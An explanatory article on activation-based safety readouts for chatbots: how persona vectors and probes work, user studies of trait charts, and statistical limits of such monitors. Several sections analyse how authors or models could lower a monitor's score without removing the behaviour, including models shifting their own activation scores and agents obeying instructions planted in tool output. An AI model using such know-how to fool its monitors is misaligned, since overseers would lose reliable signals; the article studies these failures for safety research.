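# Risks of showing internal safety signals to the people who write prompts

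## What are internal safety signals, and who would see them?

An internal safety signal is a measurement from inside a language model that indicates how strongly an unwanted trait, such as toxicity or deception, is present. AI companies use these signals to catch misuse. More recently, a few research groups have begun showing them to the people who write a chatbot's instructions.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a working interface that shows people a chart of their chatbot's traits before it has produced a word. As an invented example, suppose someone is making a companion chatbot to talk to on bad evenings. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts, that says "be warm, be supportive, always take my side". A circular chart appears, with a very short wedge for toxicity and a long one for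 sycophancy (insincere flattery and agreement). They can delete "always take my side", ask for a new chart and see whether the sycophancy wedge shrinks.

A prompt author is anyone who writes such instructions or sends messages to the finished chatbot. There are many of them. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) studied 2.1 million English-language chatbot greetings created by around 1 million users of that one site.

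### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, called activations. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A direction is a line in that space along which a trait, such as flattery, grows or shrinks. Researchers look for these directions after training, because nobody designs them into the model, and for many traits they find one that tracks the trait closely enough to be useful.

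Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) popularised the version the chart uses. Its pipeline takes a trait's name and description and generates prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference in the model's activations between the two sets of replies. The post focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two openly available models.

Two kinds of evidence support the method. First, the researchers added vectors to the model's activations, a technique called steering. The sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the "evil" vector produced talk of unethical acts. Second, they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the trait's vector was active before the reply when the model went on to show the trait. The second result matters more for a design chart, because the prompt writer wants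 to predict the model's behaviour.

For their chart, Karny and colleagues built each direction as follows.

1. A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts. For empathy, one prompt in a pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. The same model wrote 40 situations that would bring the trait out, such as a close friend losing a job.
3. The target model, a small version of Meta's Llama, answered every situation under each of the ten prompts. That makes 400 replies, and the researchers stored the activations for all of them.
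4. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers dropped replies that had not followed their prompt, such as a cold answer to an instruction to be kind.
5. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over all the remaining replies in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

The last step is easier to see with two dimensions instead of thousands. If the flattering replies average (4, 5) and the honest ones average (1, 1), subtracting the honest average from the flattering one gives a flattery direction of (3, 4).

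The direction comes from the model's replies, but the chart has to appear before the model has replied. The interface therefore measures the activations at the last token of the system prompt against the direction. This assumes that the model's state at the end of the system prompt resembles its state while answering.

### The projection formula

The measurement itself is a projection, which gives the distance that one vector reaches along another. With $a$ for the activations and $v$ for the trait direction, the score is

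$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The bottom is the length of $v$. For $a = (2, 1)$ and $v = (3, 4)$, the dot product is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and the length is 5, so the score is 2. Dividing by the square of the length instead gives 10/25, or 0.4.

Published interfaces have used both versions. The formula in *Neural Transparency* divides by the length (a later sentence mentions normalising by the length, which may mean the same division or a second one). A follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), divides by the squared length, because trait vectors differ in length and this makes their scores easier to compare. Dividing by the squared length also means the gap between the two group averages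 is always exactly 1. In the toy example, the flattering average scores 1.28 and the honest average 0.28.

That 0.28 is positive, and on the 2025 chart, positive scores represent a trait and negative scores represent its opposite. But the formula doesn't guarantee that zero is midway between the two groups, because the position of zero depends on where the groups lie.

A projection also discards everything that does not lie along the line. The points (2, 1) and (6, −2) are far apart, but both score 2. With thousands of dimensions, there are vastly more ways for two quite different internal states to share a score.

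The prompt's author sees a scaled version of $s$. For each trait, Karny and colleagues generated 50 prompts meant to push it to either extreme, then divided each score by the most extreme value they had found on the same side of zero. A flattery wedge at 0.3 therefore means 30 percent of the highest reading those prompts produced, not a 30 percent chance of flattery.

### Trained probes

The other common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains one. The researchers start with prompts labeled harmful or harmless, run each through the model, and store the activations from a layer near the middle. They then adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Running the finished probe takes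 very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

In the simplest case, the weights of a trained probe are a direction, and scoring is the same projection as before. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains that a trained probe and a difference of averages both project onto a line and differ only in how the line is found.

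The difference matters because averages leave out scatter, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the earlier example, the groups are centred on (4, 5) and (1, 1). Suppose that in both groups the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second, which varies independently, has a standard deviation of 4. Along the line (3, 4), the two centres are then about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and many replies land nearer the wrong centre. A line that corrects for the noise, (3, 0.25), depends almost entirely on the first coordinate. The centres are about 3.2 standard deviations apart along this line, which makes it a far better detector from the same data.

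Experiments do not consistently favour training, however. Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on one Llama model with material unlike the training data. They measured how often a random example of the behaviour outscored a random example without it (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. For deception, the best trained probe reached 0.72 and the best difference of averages 0.70. For sycophancy, the difference of averages scored highest, at 0.88. It is also simpler to compute, and Karny and colleagues chose it partly because it needs less data and no training.

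The directions in a model's activations that best detect a trait may not be the ones that best steer the model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering alters activations directly, which prompt authors cannot do, so the result does not directly apply to prompt changes. But it is a reason not to assume that a change that lowers a good detector's score also lowers the behaviour.

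### Thresholds and errors

A readout is a displayed score that the reader can ignore. A monitor is a detector whose score the provider acts on, for example by blocking a reply. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the provider acts.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Suppose a monitor checks 50 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 40 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless. Its miss rate, the share of harmful conversations it fails to flag, is 10 in 50, or 20 percent. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Technical papers call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

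Providers can tolerate few false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. In computer security, legitimate defence is often hard to tell apart from forbidden attack. Small false alarm rates also add up over repeated checks, and Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5 percent rate becomes 40.1 percent if one harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to go off.

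Gao also gives an example of a signal that ranks cases well but fails as an alarm. The probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. It scored 0.92 on the ranking measure above, but with the threshold set to allow a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent complied. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases before drawing firm conclusions, so this result is a warning more than an estimate of the detection rate. Still, a provider could easily have a signal that is good enough to display on a chart but far too unreliable to use for blocking people.

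### One signal, two uses

When the signal is used as a design aid, it goes to the person writing the prompt, who uses it to revise a draft. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn says the group chose the moment of design "because that is where prevention is possible". Bajwa and Poesio's interface instead uses colour to show a score for each token of a pasted conversation. Anthropic also helped build a public demo that plots a chat along the "Assistant Axis", the average difference in activations between a model's usual helpful character and other characters it can play.

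When the signal is used as a monitor, it goes to the provider, as with the probes Google has deployed for Gemini, and the prompt's author may never learn that it exists. Anthropic's persona vectors post suggests that either developers or users could step in when a reading drifts in the wrong direction. But when a commercial model's internals are private, only the provider can compute the reading, so the provider decides whether authors see it.

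Toxicity scores for ordinary text have already been used both to moderate people's posts and to warn the people writing them. The forum software Discourse has settings that let a site flag posts by their score from Perspective, a Google service that closes at the end of 2026, and warn people while they are still typing. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, reported that the gaming platform FACEIT used the score to issue both warnings and bans. The arrangement would be the same with internal safety signals, except that Perspective scores text rather than activations.

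The difficulty is that authors can edit their prompts in response to the score. Suppose the provider blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5 for flattery, and shows authors the score. An author sees 0.6, rewords a sentence, and gets 0.48, so the prompt is accepted. The edit may have removed what was causing the flattery, or it may have shifted the activations so that the same flattery scores lower. The second case is gaming: changing a score without changing the quality it is meant to measure. The provider can't tell from the score which of these happened. If the provider measured its miss rate on prompts whose authors could not see the score, that rate may no longer apply once authors can see it and edit accordingly, because the prompts just under the threshold are then a different population.

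Researchers who train a model against its own internal signals face a related problem. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that such training optimises the model against "the very instrument used to observe it". In some of their runs, the original detector got much worse even though the bad behaviour had gone, but a newly fitted detector could usually find the concept again. Prompt authors have much weaker tools, since they can change the words but not the model, so this is only an analogy. But it suggests that the damage depends on how directly the score feeds back into what it measures.

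### Three kinds of author

How much the loop matters depends on who is in it. An honest author wants a chatbot that behaves well and would be dismayed to learn that it flatters. The readout gives this author information they lacked, and hiding it to protect a monitor has a real drawback, because they keep writing prompts without that information.

The author who only wants to pass a check does not care much whether an edit fixes the behaviour or just lowers the score. For example, if a chatbot marketplace lists nothing that scores above 0.5 for flattery, a developer with a launch on Friday may mean no harm but will make whichever edit lowers the score fastest. Honest authors can also join this group. After four false alarms on a harmless prompt, an author may stop asking what the score means and start looking for wording that passes.

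Some prompt authors want harmful output. These are the "malicious users" whom Kramár and colleagues built their probes to stop. A low score is useful to them only if the model still behaves harmfully, so they will check the replies as carefully as an honest author does, but to confirm that the harmful behaviour remains. Seeing the score spares them some guesswork about what the monitor can detect.

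From the provider's side the three can be hard to tell apart. Each of them reads the score, edits the prompt and looks again.

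## What did people do when they were shown these readouts?

Researchers have run three main user studies in which people used a chatbot alongside scores computed from its activations. Participants liked the displays in all three. But only one had participants write the system prompt. In that study, the display had no detectable effect on how often they revised the prompt or on the chatbot's final trait scores.

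### TalkTuner

TalkTuner, the earliest of these displays, showed people a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes on a Llama model to read these estimates and displayed each one beside the chat with a confidence percentage. Users could pin an estimate to a different value, which steered the model's activations so that the chatbot answered as though the new value were true.

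Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried a dashboard that showed a chatbot's estimates about them while they asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates. One participant said of the dashboard, "It makes me analyze how I was speaking."

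The controls also revealed behaviour that reduced trust. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male.

She had found a false setting that helped her. This wasn't gaming the readout, because the control changed the chatbot's behaviour as well as the displayed value.

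### The 2025 study of prompt authors

To test their sunburst chart, Karny and colleagues recruited 80 adults in the United States and asked each to design a companion chatbot that could give emotional support through difficult times. They chose this task partly because millions of people use chatbots this way, and partly to avoid explicitly adversarial tasks for ethical reasons.

Each participant wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters, then predicted, from 0 to 10, where the chatbot would fall between the two ends of eight traits, such as sycophantic and honest. Next, 42 of them generated the chart, which colours desirable traits green, harmful ones red and neutral ones grey. The other 38 saw only a list of trait definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could edit the prompt at any point. Editing erased the conversation, and the chart group also had to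 generate a new chart.

#### What participants expected

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 trait labels. (The chart has 16 labels, two per trait, but the researchers left out the toxic label because it never rose above zero for anyone.) On average, people expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. The largest error was for seriousness, which they underestimated by about 1.8 standard deviations.

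Karny and colleagues call this a pronounced optimism bias. The evidence for that is weaker than "11 of 15" sounds. Honest and sycophantic are two ends of a single score, so a person who expects too much honesty will tend to expect too little sycophancy, and that counts as two errors. The 11 errors come from eight scores, although each of the eight contributed at least one. Two of the errors also went against the pattern, with participants slightly overestimating "antisocial" and slightly underestimating "respectful". Both are small enough to be chance, given that the researchers ran fifteen tests.

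The ratings and the chart also use scales with different end points. Someone who rates their chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy decides what a 9 means, whereas a full wedge on the chart means the most extreme reading that the researchers' test prompts produced. A person could therefore understand their chatbot perfectly well and still "overestimate" its empathy. Karny and colleagues raise a related worry, that converting the coarse ratings into scores may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

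People's predictions matched the order of the scores better than the scores themselves. The predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 labels. For empathy the correlation was 0.68 (1 would be perfect), so participants who expected more empathy had generally written prompts that scored higher for it.

#### What they did with the chart

The chart group neither revised their prompts more often nor ended up with different chatbots. If people misjudge their chatbots and the chart corrects them, at least one of these differences should have appeared. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the chart had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value under 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

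| Average per participant | With chart | Without chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| Chat messages | 8.19 | 9.13 | 0.45 |
| "Arrived at desired character" (of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | 0.32 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.04 |

The final prompts also had similar scores in both groups for every trait.

Participants wrote an average of 1.64 prompts each, which is less than one revision per person, so they rarely edited a prompt and rechecked the chart. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most reasonable prompts for a supportive chatbot produce something acceptable, and that one short session gave people little chance to learn how the chart responds. Participants in both groups asked for more time. They also lost the conversation with every edit, which probably discouraged revision.

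The study was also small. With groups of this size, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, and they will often miss smaller ones. So the result is decent evidence against a large effect on how people write prompts, but not against a modest one.

At least one participant got a useful warning from the chart. They had asked for truth and honesty, and noticed that the chart did not show the chatbot prioritizing them. "Then the bot presented false information," they wrote. The chart is meant to give this kind of warning, but this is a single anecdote.

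#### Did the chart raise trust?

Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, and Pataranutaporn repeats this in the MIT interview. But the chart group had reported slightly higher trust before seeing it, though that difference could easily be chance. The change in trust, which is the more direct test, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Trust afterwards was also the only one of ten survey comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. The chart may have raised trust, but this study is weak evidence that it did.

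The chatbots made by the group that saw the chart scored no better, and the group's members were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did rate the chart as very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05). If the chart reassures an author who then launches the same chatbot they would have launched anyway, the chatbot is no safer. Pataranutaporn interprets the result to mean that "transparency alone is not enough".

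### The 2026 follow-up

In their follow-up, Karny and colleagues tested whether a display helps people judge a chatbot as a conversation goes on. The researchers supplied two system prompts, one for a helpful assistant and one for an opinionated character willing to role-play, rather than having the 246 participants write their own. Participants read a prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again.

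Everyone did this once with no display. They then did it again with the other prompt, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- 81 people again had no display.
- 85 people had a static chart, computed from the system prompt alone.
- 80 people had a live chart that updated after every message they sent. It also plotted the history of a trait and flagged whichever trait had just moved most.

The researchers measured each person's accuracy as

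$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the person's rating for trait $t$, rescaled from −1 to 1, and $s_t$ is the score computed from the model's activations. Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. The main measure compared ratings given after the chat with scores averaged over the whole conversation.

On that measure, errors were 0.36 standard deviations lower for people with either display than for people with none. If errors follow a bell curve, about 64 percent of people with a display did better than the average person without one, compared with the 50 percent expected if displays made no difference. The benefit was concentrated in the role-play chatbot, whose scores varied more.

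The live chart beat the static one by 0.32 standard deviations. One participant who used the static chart to guide their ratings called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although its score had been strongly on the honest side for 10 of 13 turns.

The live chart's advantage is the less certain of the two results. It appeared on the main measure (p = 0.037) but not when the researchers compared ratings with the score at the start or end of the conversation. They say they expected this, because participants were judging the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the analysis, so readers have to take the choice of main measure on trust.

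#### Overconfidence

Over the study, people without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, rating it 0.41 points higher on a 7-point scale (p = 0.046), although their accuracy had not improved. People with a display showed no such rise. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that displays temper overconfidence.

This effect would be valuable, because a prompt author who knows they can't predict a chatbot has a reason to test it. But the reported test is for the rise within the control group, and a significant rise in one group with no significant rise in another does not show that the groups differ. The p-value is also only just under the significance threshold.

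Trust, like confidence, rose among people without a display (by 0.27 points) but not among people with one. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the chart increased trust. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they give little support to any general claim about how these displays affect trust.

### Accuracy compared with what?

In the error formula, $s_t$ is the readout itself, so the main finding is that people who could see the readout gave ratings closer to it.

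Karny and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that participants could not simply copy the answer because they had to judge the whole conversation and the display showed one moment at a time. They are right that people with the live chart had to do something harder than copying. But a participant who ignored the chatbot and averaged the chart's values in their head would have got an excellent result. The study shows that ordinary people can read such a display and remember what it showed. Whether they also understood the chatbot's behaviour better depends on how well the readout tracks that behaviour, which the user study did not measure independently.

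In the session without a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of talking to the chatbot than before they started. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies does not help people form an accurate picture of its underlying behaviour. But the error would also have risen if people had learned something true about the chatbot's behaviour that the scores missed.

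With the live chart on screen, one participant asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. Afterwards, they described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the empathy score was negative, meaning unempathetic, on every turn, and averaged −0.38. The participant said of the chart, "I looked at it but it didn't sway my behavior."

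Karny and colleagues treat this as a failure to use the display, and the participant's overall accuracy was in the bottom eighth. But the participant may have been right. The researchers note that the replies read as supportive on the surface. They prefer activations to text because a model can be disposed to flatter someone without the flattery being obvious in what it writes. That reasoning makes sense for sycophancy or deception, which the text can conceal, but it is harder to apply to empathy, because a chatbot's kindness consists mostly of what it writes. The score also comes from the end of the user's message, before the reply exists, whereas the participant was judging the replies.

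Another participant's record supports the readout, because their judgement matched a current score they could not see. This person had the static chart, which showed a very slightly empathetic chatbot throughout. Partway through, they changed the subject to retirement savings. The current score fell to −0.65 and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. They called the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7.

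A third participant, who asked the assistant about politics and retirement savings, also saw negative empathy scores, averaging −0.46. All three conversations were mostly requests for information or advice, so the score may drop whenever the subject is practical, whatever the tone of the reply. Three conversations can't establish that, especially as the researchers picked their cases from the extremes of accuracy. A better test would be to ask people who can't see any scores to rate how empathetic the replies in the saved conversations are.

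### Nobody had a reason to game the display

Neither MIT study tied a bonus, threshold or approval to the score. In the 2025 study, the prompt authors' only reason to want a shorter sycophancy wedge was that they wanted a less sycophantic chatbot. In the follow-up, participants could not edit the system prompt. Because participants in both studies had nothing to gain from a misleading score, the results are not evidence that prompt authors would refrain from manipulating the score if a launch depended on it.

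Toxicity is the trait that a provider would most obviously want to block, but the toxic wedge was at zero for all 80 participants in the 2025 study. Nobody had a high toxicity reading to lower, whether by fixing the prompt or by disguising it.

There are hints that prompt authors could game the scores. While preparing the 2025 chart, Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content, so an author who needed a smaller score might discover that padding the prompt reduces it. In the follow-up, at least one person learned from the live display what moves the scores. "I would watch it swing as I asked a new question," wrote the participant who had asked about politics and savings. They then compared the percentages and noted which questions had the largest effect. They were only trying to understand the chatbot, but an author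 trying to get under a threshold would do the same thing.

The 2025 paper lists "adversarial task conditions" as future work, in which people must avoid particular dangerous traits, meet strict behavioural requirements or repair a problematic persona. Such tasks would give prompt writers a reason to use the chart, but they would reveal gaming only if someone also judged the chatbot's replies independently. The follow-up's ethics statement discusses manipulation of the display, but by a provider that lowers the displayed sycophancy to make its product look safer.

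No published study appears to have filled this gap. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, November 2026), which two of the MIT researchers co-wrote, surveys interfaces to model internals. Of the 11 interfaces it lists, only TalkTuner and the two MIT displays are for lay users. Its discussion of social risks covers privacy and the temptation to treat a model as a person, but not gaming of the readouts. *PatchLens* (2026) showed model internals to 61 non-experts, but its purpose was to teach them how language models work, and it gave them no safety score to lower.

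The closest experiments used either a different kind of score or a different kind of writer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people swapped words in film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier while watching its confidence change. This score was live, but the standalone classifier computed it from the review's text. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) used a live activation score, but language models did the writing. When told to raise or lower their own scores, two of the five models moved them clearly, by 24 and 11 points on a 100-point scale, and the other three barely moved them.

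## Can a safe reading mislead an honest author?

A safe reading can mislead an honest author, usually about how much a chatbot has improved and less often about whether it has improved at all. An author who redrafts a prompt until its flattery reading falls will normally get a less flattering chatbot, but the flattery will have fallen by less than the reading. This happens even if the author isn't trying to game the reading.

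The general problem is called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Part of the problem is statistical and applies even to people acting in good faith, though the law is mostly quoted about cheating or schools that teach to the test.

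### Keeping the lowest reading

A reading is the true level of a trait plus some error. Suppose an author writes three drafts whose true flattery levels, which nobody can observe, are 40, 45 and 50. The readout is off by +5, 0 and −15, so the author sees 45, 45 and 35. They keep the third draft because it has the lowest reading, even though it is the most flattering.

When an author compares several drafts, the one with the lowest reading probably has less of the trait being measured, but its measurement error probably also happened to point downwards. An author who keeps that draft selects for both, and can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

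The same thing happens with exams. The students with the top marks were partly good and partly lucky, so they do slightly worse on average on a second exam. Prompt authors are in a worse position than examiners because recomputing the reading for the same prompt gives the same number, with the same error. They can find the error only by looking at the chatbot's replies.

### How accurate are the MIT readouts?

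The size of the problem depends on how closely the readings follow the trait. Karny and colleagues report this as an R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with another. An R-squared of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line explains none of the variation.

For the 2025 chart, Karny and colleagues asked a language model to write system prompts that would express a trait at a given level from 1 to 5. They made five prompts for each level, or 25 per trait, and compared the requested levels with the scores. The R-squared was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was about 0.56 for sycophancy, almost the same for encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

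Karny and colleagues included toxicity, sycophancy and hallucination among the eight traits specifically to warn people about safety problems. The readings for two of these three are among the least accurate. They suggest that hallucination is hard to bring out consistently, and that the model's refusals may have left them with fewer usable examples for the safety traits.

In the follow-up, Karny and colleagues used a larger Llama model and 100 prompts per trait, spread over ten levels. They got much better results, with an R-squared of at least 0.90 for all six traits, including flattery. The older chart's 0.56 should therefore not be treated as the limit of the method. Hallucination was not among the six traits, so there is no newer figure to replace 0.34.

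All of these figures compare the score with the level of the trait that a prompt requested, and nobody checked them against how the chatbot then behaved. In the follow-up, three people rated the text of 60 prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on the ten-point scale. That is good evidence that the prompts requested what they were meant to, but it doesn't show that the chatbot complied. The R-squared would be just as high if the score tracked the request closely and the behaviour less closely.

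The published accuracy figures for the 2025 chart may also be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have used the same 25 prompts to choose a layer of the model and to test its scores. They computed scores from every layer, kept the layer with the highest average R-squared, and then used the same kind of regression to show that the scores were accurate. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so I don't expect this to matter much.

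### Twenty drafts

Suppose an author writes 20 drafts and keeps the one with the lowest flattery reading. We can measure both the reading and the true trait in standard deviations from the average draft. If the drafts are independent and their readings follow a bell curve, the reading the author sees for the kept draft will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean.

The best guess at the true trait $t$, given a reading $r$, is the reading shrunk by the correlation between the two:

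$$E[t \mid r] = \rho\, r, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{R^2}$$

With an R-squared of 0.90, the correlation is 0.949, so the trait falls by 0.949 × 1.87 = 1.77. With an R-squared of 0.34, the correlation is 0.583 and the trait falls by 1.09. The table applies this calculation to the 2025 chart, assuming the chart's validation figures are accurate.

| Trait on the 2025 chart | R-squared | Reading falls by | True trait falls by |
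|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate trait | 0.90 | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| Least accurate of the top five | 0.73 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 1.87 | 1.09 |

On these numbers, even the hallucination reading is useful. An author who picks the draft with the best reading of the 20 gets an average improvement of 1.09 standard deviations, compared with none for picking at random. The harm comes from believing the improvement is 1.87. There is also roughly a one in ten chance that the chosen draft has *more* of the trait than the average draft, though this almost never happens at an R-squared of 0.90.

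Stopping at the first acceptable draft has much the same effect as keeping the best one. An author who redrafts until the reading is at least 1.5 standard deviations below average will need about 15 drafts, and the final draft will read 1.94 below average. If the readings predict the true level with an R-squared of 0.34, that draft's true level will be only 1.13 below average.

The gap grows with the number of drafts. Participants in the 2025 study wrote fewer than two prompts each, so selection can hardly have affected them. With two drafts, the lower reading is only 0.56 standard deviations below average, and the trait falls by 0.33 in the worst row of the table. But someone could easily have a language model rewrite a prompt 1,000 times and keep the version with the lowest score. The reading would then fall by 3.24 and the trait by 1.89.

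#### Similar drafts

The calculation assumes that the 20 drafts differ from one another as much as the validation prompts did. The validation prompts ranged from the lowest level of a trait to the highest, whereas an author's drafts are mostly versions of the same chatbot. If the true differences are smaller and the errors stay the same size, error accounts for more of the difference between the drafts' readings.

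For the most accurately measured trait, 0.90 of the variance in the readings is real and 0.10 is error. If the author's drafts have a third of the spread in the true trait, the real part drops to a ninth, or 0.10, because variance is the square of the spread. The R-squared among these drafts is then 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, and the trait falls by 1.32 of the drafts' own standard deviations. The same adjustment lowers the R-squared for hallucination from 0.34 to about 0.05, so the trait falls by only 0.43 while the reading still falls by 1.87.

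Similar drafts may also share some of their error, which helps a little because an error common to all 20 can't affect which of them scores lowest. But the shared error remains in the reading, so the author may choose the right draft and still be wrong about how much its score understates the risk.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

The other assumption is that errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones are extremely rare. A readout with heavy-tailed errors is usually close but occasionally far off, and choosing the lowest of many readings tends to select the cases where it is far off.

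As an invented example, suppose a readout measures a trait perfectly, except that one draft in 20 contains a phrase that lowers its reading by five standard deviations. In 64 percent of batches of 20, at least one draft has this glitch, and a draft with the glitch almost always gets the lowest reading and is chosen. If only one draft has it, that draft is on average no better than the others. Averaged over all batches, choosing the lowest reading reduces the trait by about 0.84 standard deviations. This readout has an R-squared of 0.46. With the same R-squared but bell-curve errors, the trait would have fallen by 1.26.

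Nobody seems to have published how the errors in the MIT readouts are distributed, and 25 prompts per trait would be too few to reliably reveal a glitch that occurs one time in twenty. An R-squared can't reveal it either, because it summarises typical accuracy and the lowest-scoring draft is by definition not typical.

### Errors that point the same way

Some errors are systematic, so an honest author can more easily run into them. For example, shorter prompts tend to get more extreme scores on the 2025 chart.

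Honest drafts tend to get longer. Someone who starts with "be warm, be supportive, always take my side" might add a few sentences about what the bad evenings are like and how long the replies should be. The extra length alone could shrink the flattery wedge, even though the instruction to take their side is still there. It should shrink the empathy wedge too, so an author who sees every wedge shrink at once has some reason to suspect that length is the cause.

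Karny and colleagues think the length effect comes from averaging over more tokens, which adds noise. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the score, which uses only the last token of the system prompt. They also found that scores were stable only when the sentences were complete and properly punctuated. This is less surprising, since leaving off the final full stop changes which token the score depends on.

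The follow-up has a different weakness, which concerns flattery in particular. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated conversations in which some messages were meant to bring out a trait, and measured how far each message moved that trait's score on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Messages meant to bring out | Helpful assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.66 | +0.69 |
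| Toxicity | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Flattery | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Honesty (the opposite of flattery) | −0.23 | −0.14 |

All the scores moved in the intended direction, as Karny and colleagues wanted to show. But messages designed to raise flattery barely raised it, and for the assistant, messages designed to bring out honesty had almost four times as large an effect. The same readout had an R-squared of at least 0.90 when *system prompts* asked for different amounts of flattery.

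The messages may have failed to make the model flatter much more than before, or they may have succeeded and the score mostly missed the change. The score changes alone aren't enough to tell which. If the score did miss it, a companion chatbot's author might send the chatbot a few leading messages, see the flattery wedge stay short, and wrongly conclude that it resists pressure.

### Why deception is harder to measure

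A rater can usually decide whether a reply is toxic by reading it. Whether the reply is deceptive also depends on what information the model has and what the reply is for. A false statement might be a mistake or part of a story the user asked for, and a true statement can still mislead.

One of the two test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used for their deception probes contains 27 scenarios, each with an honest version and a deceptive one. The user's question and the assistant's answer are identical in both versions. Only the background in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive, so no rater could label these examples from the reply alone.

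#### Labelling by instruction

Researchers often get round this by telling a model to be honest or deceptive and using the instruction as the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such labels are right. If the two instructions are equally common, the label matches whether the model actually lied at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

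where each $d$ is the share of replies in which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies in 10 percent of replies when told to be honest and 60 percent when told to deceive, the labels are right 75 percent of the time. A probe trained on them would learn from a data set in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

In the paper's experiments, probes of this kind did not rank actual lying consistently. The researchers also tested them on inserted replies that made no relevant claim, and so contained no lie under either instruction. The probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A probe can therefore get an excellent score on its test by detecting that someone asked for deception.

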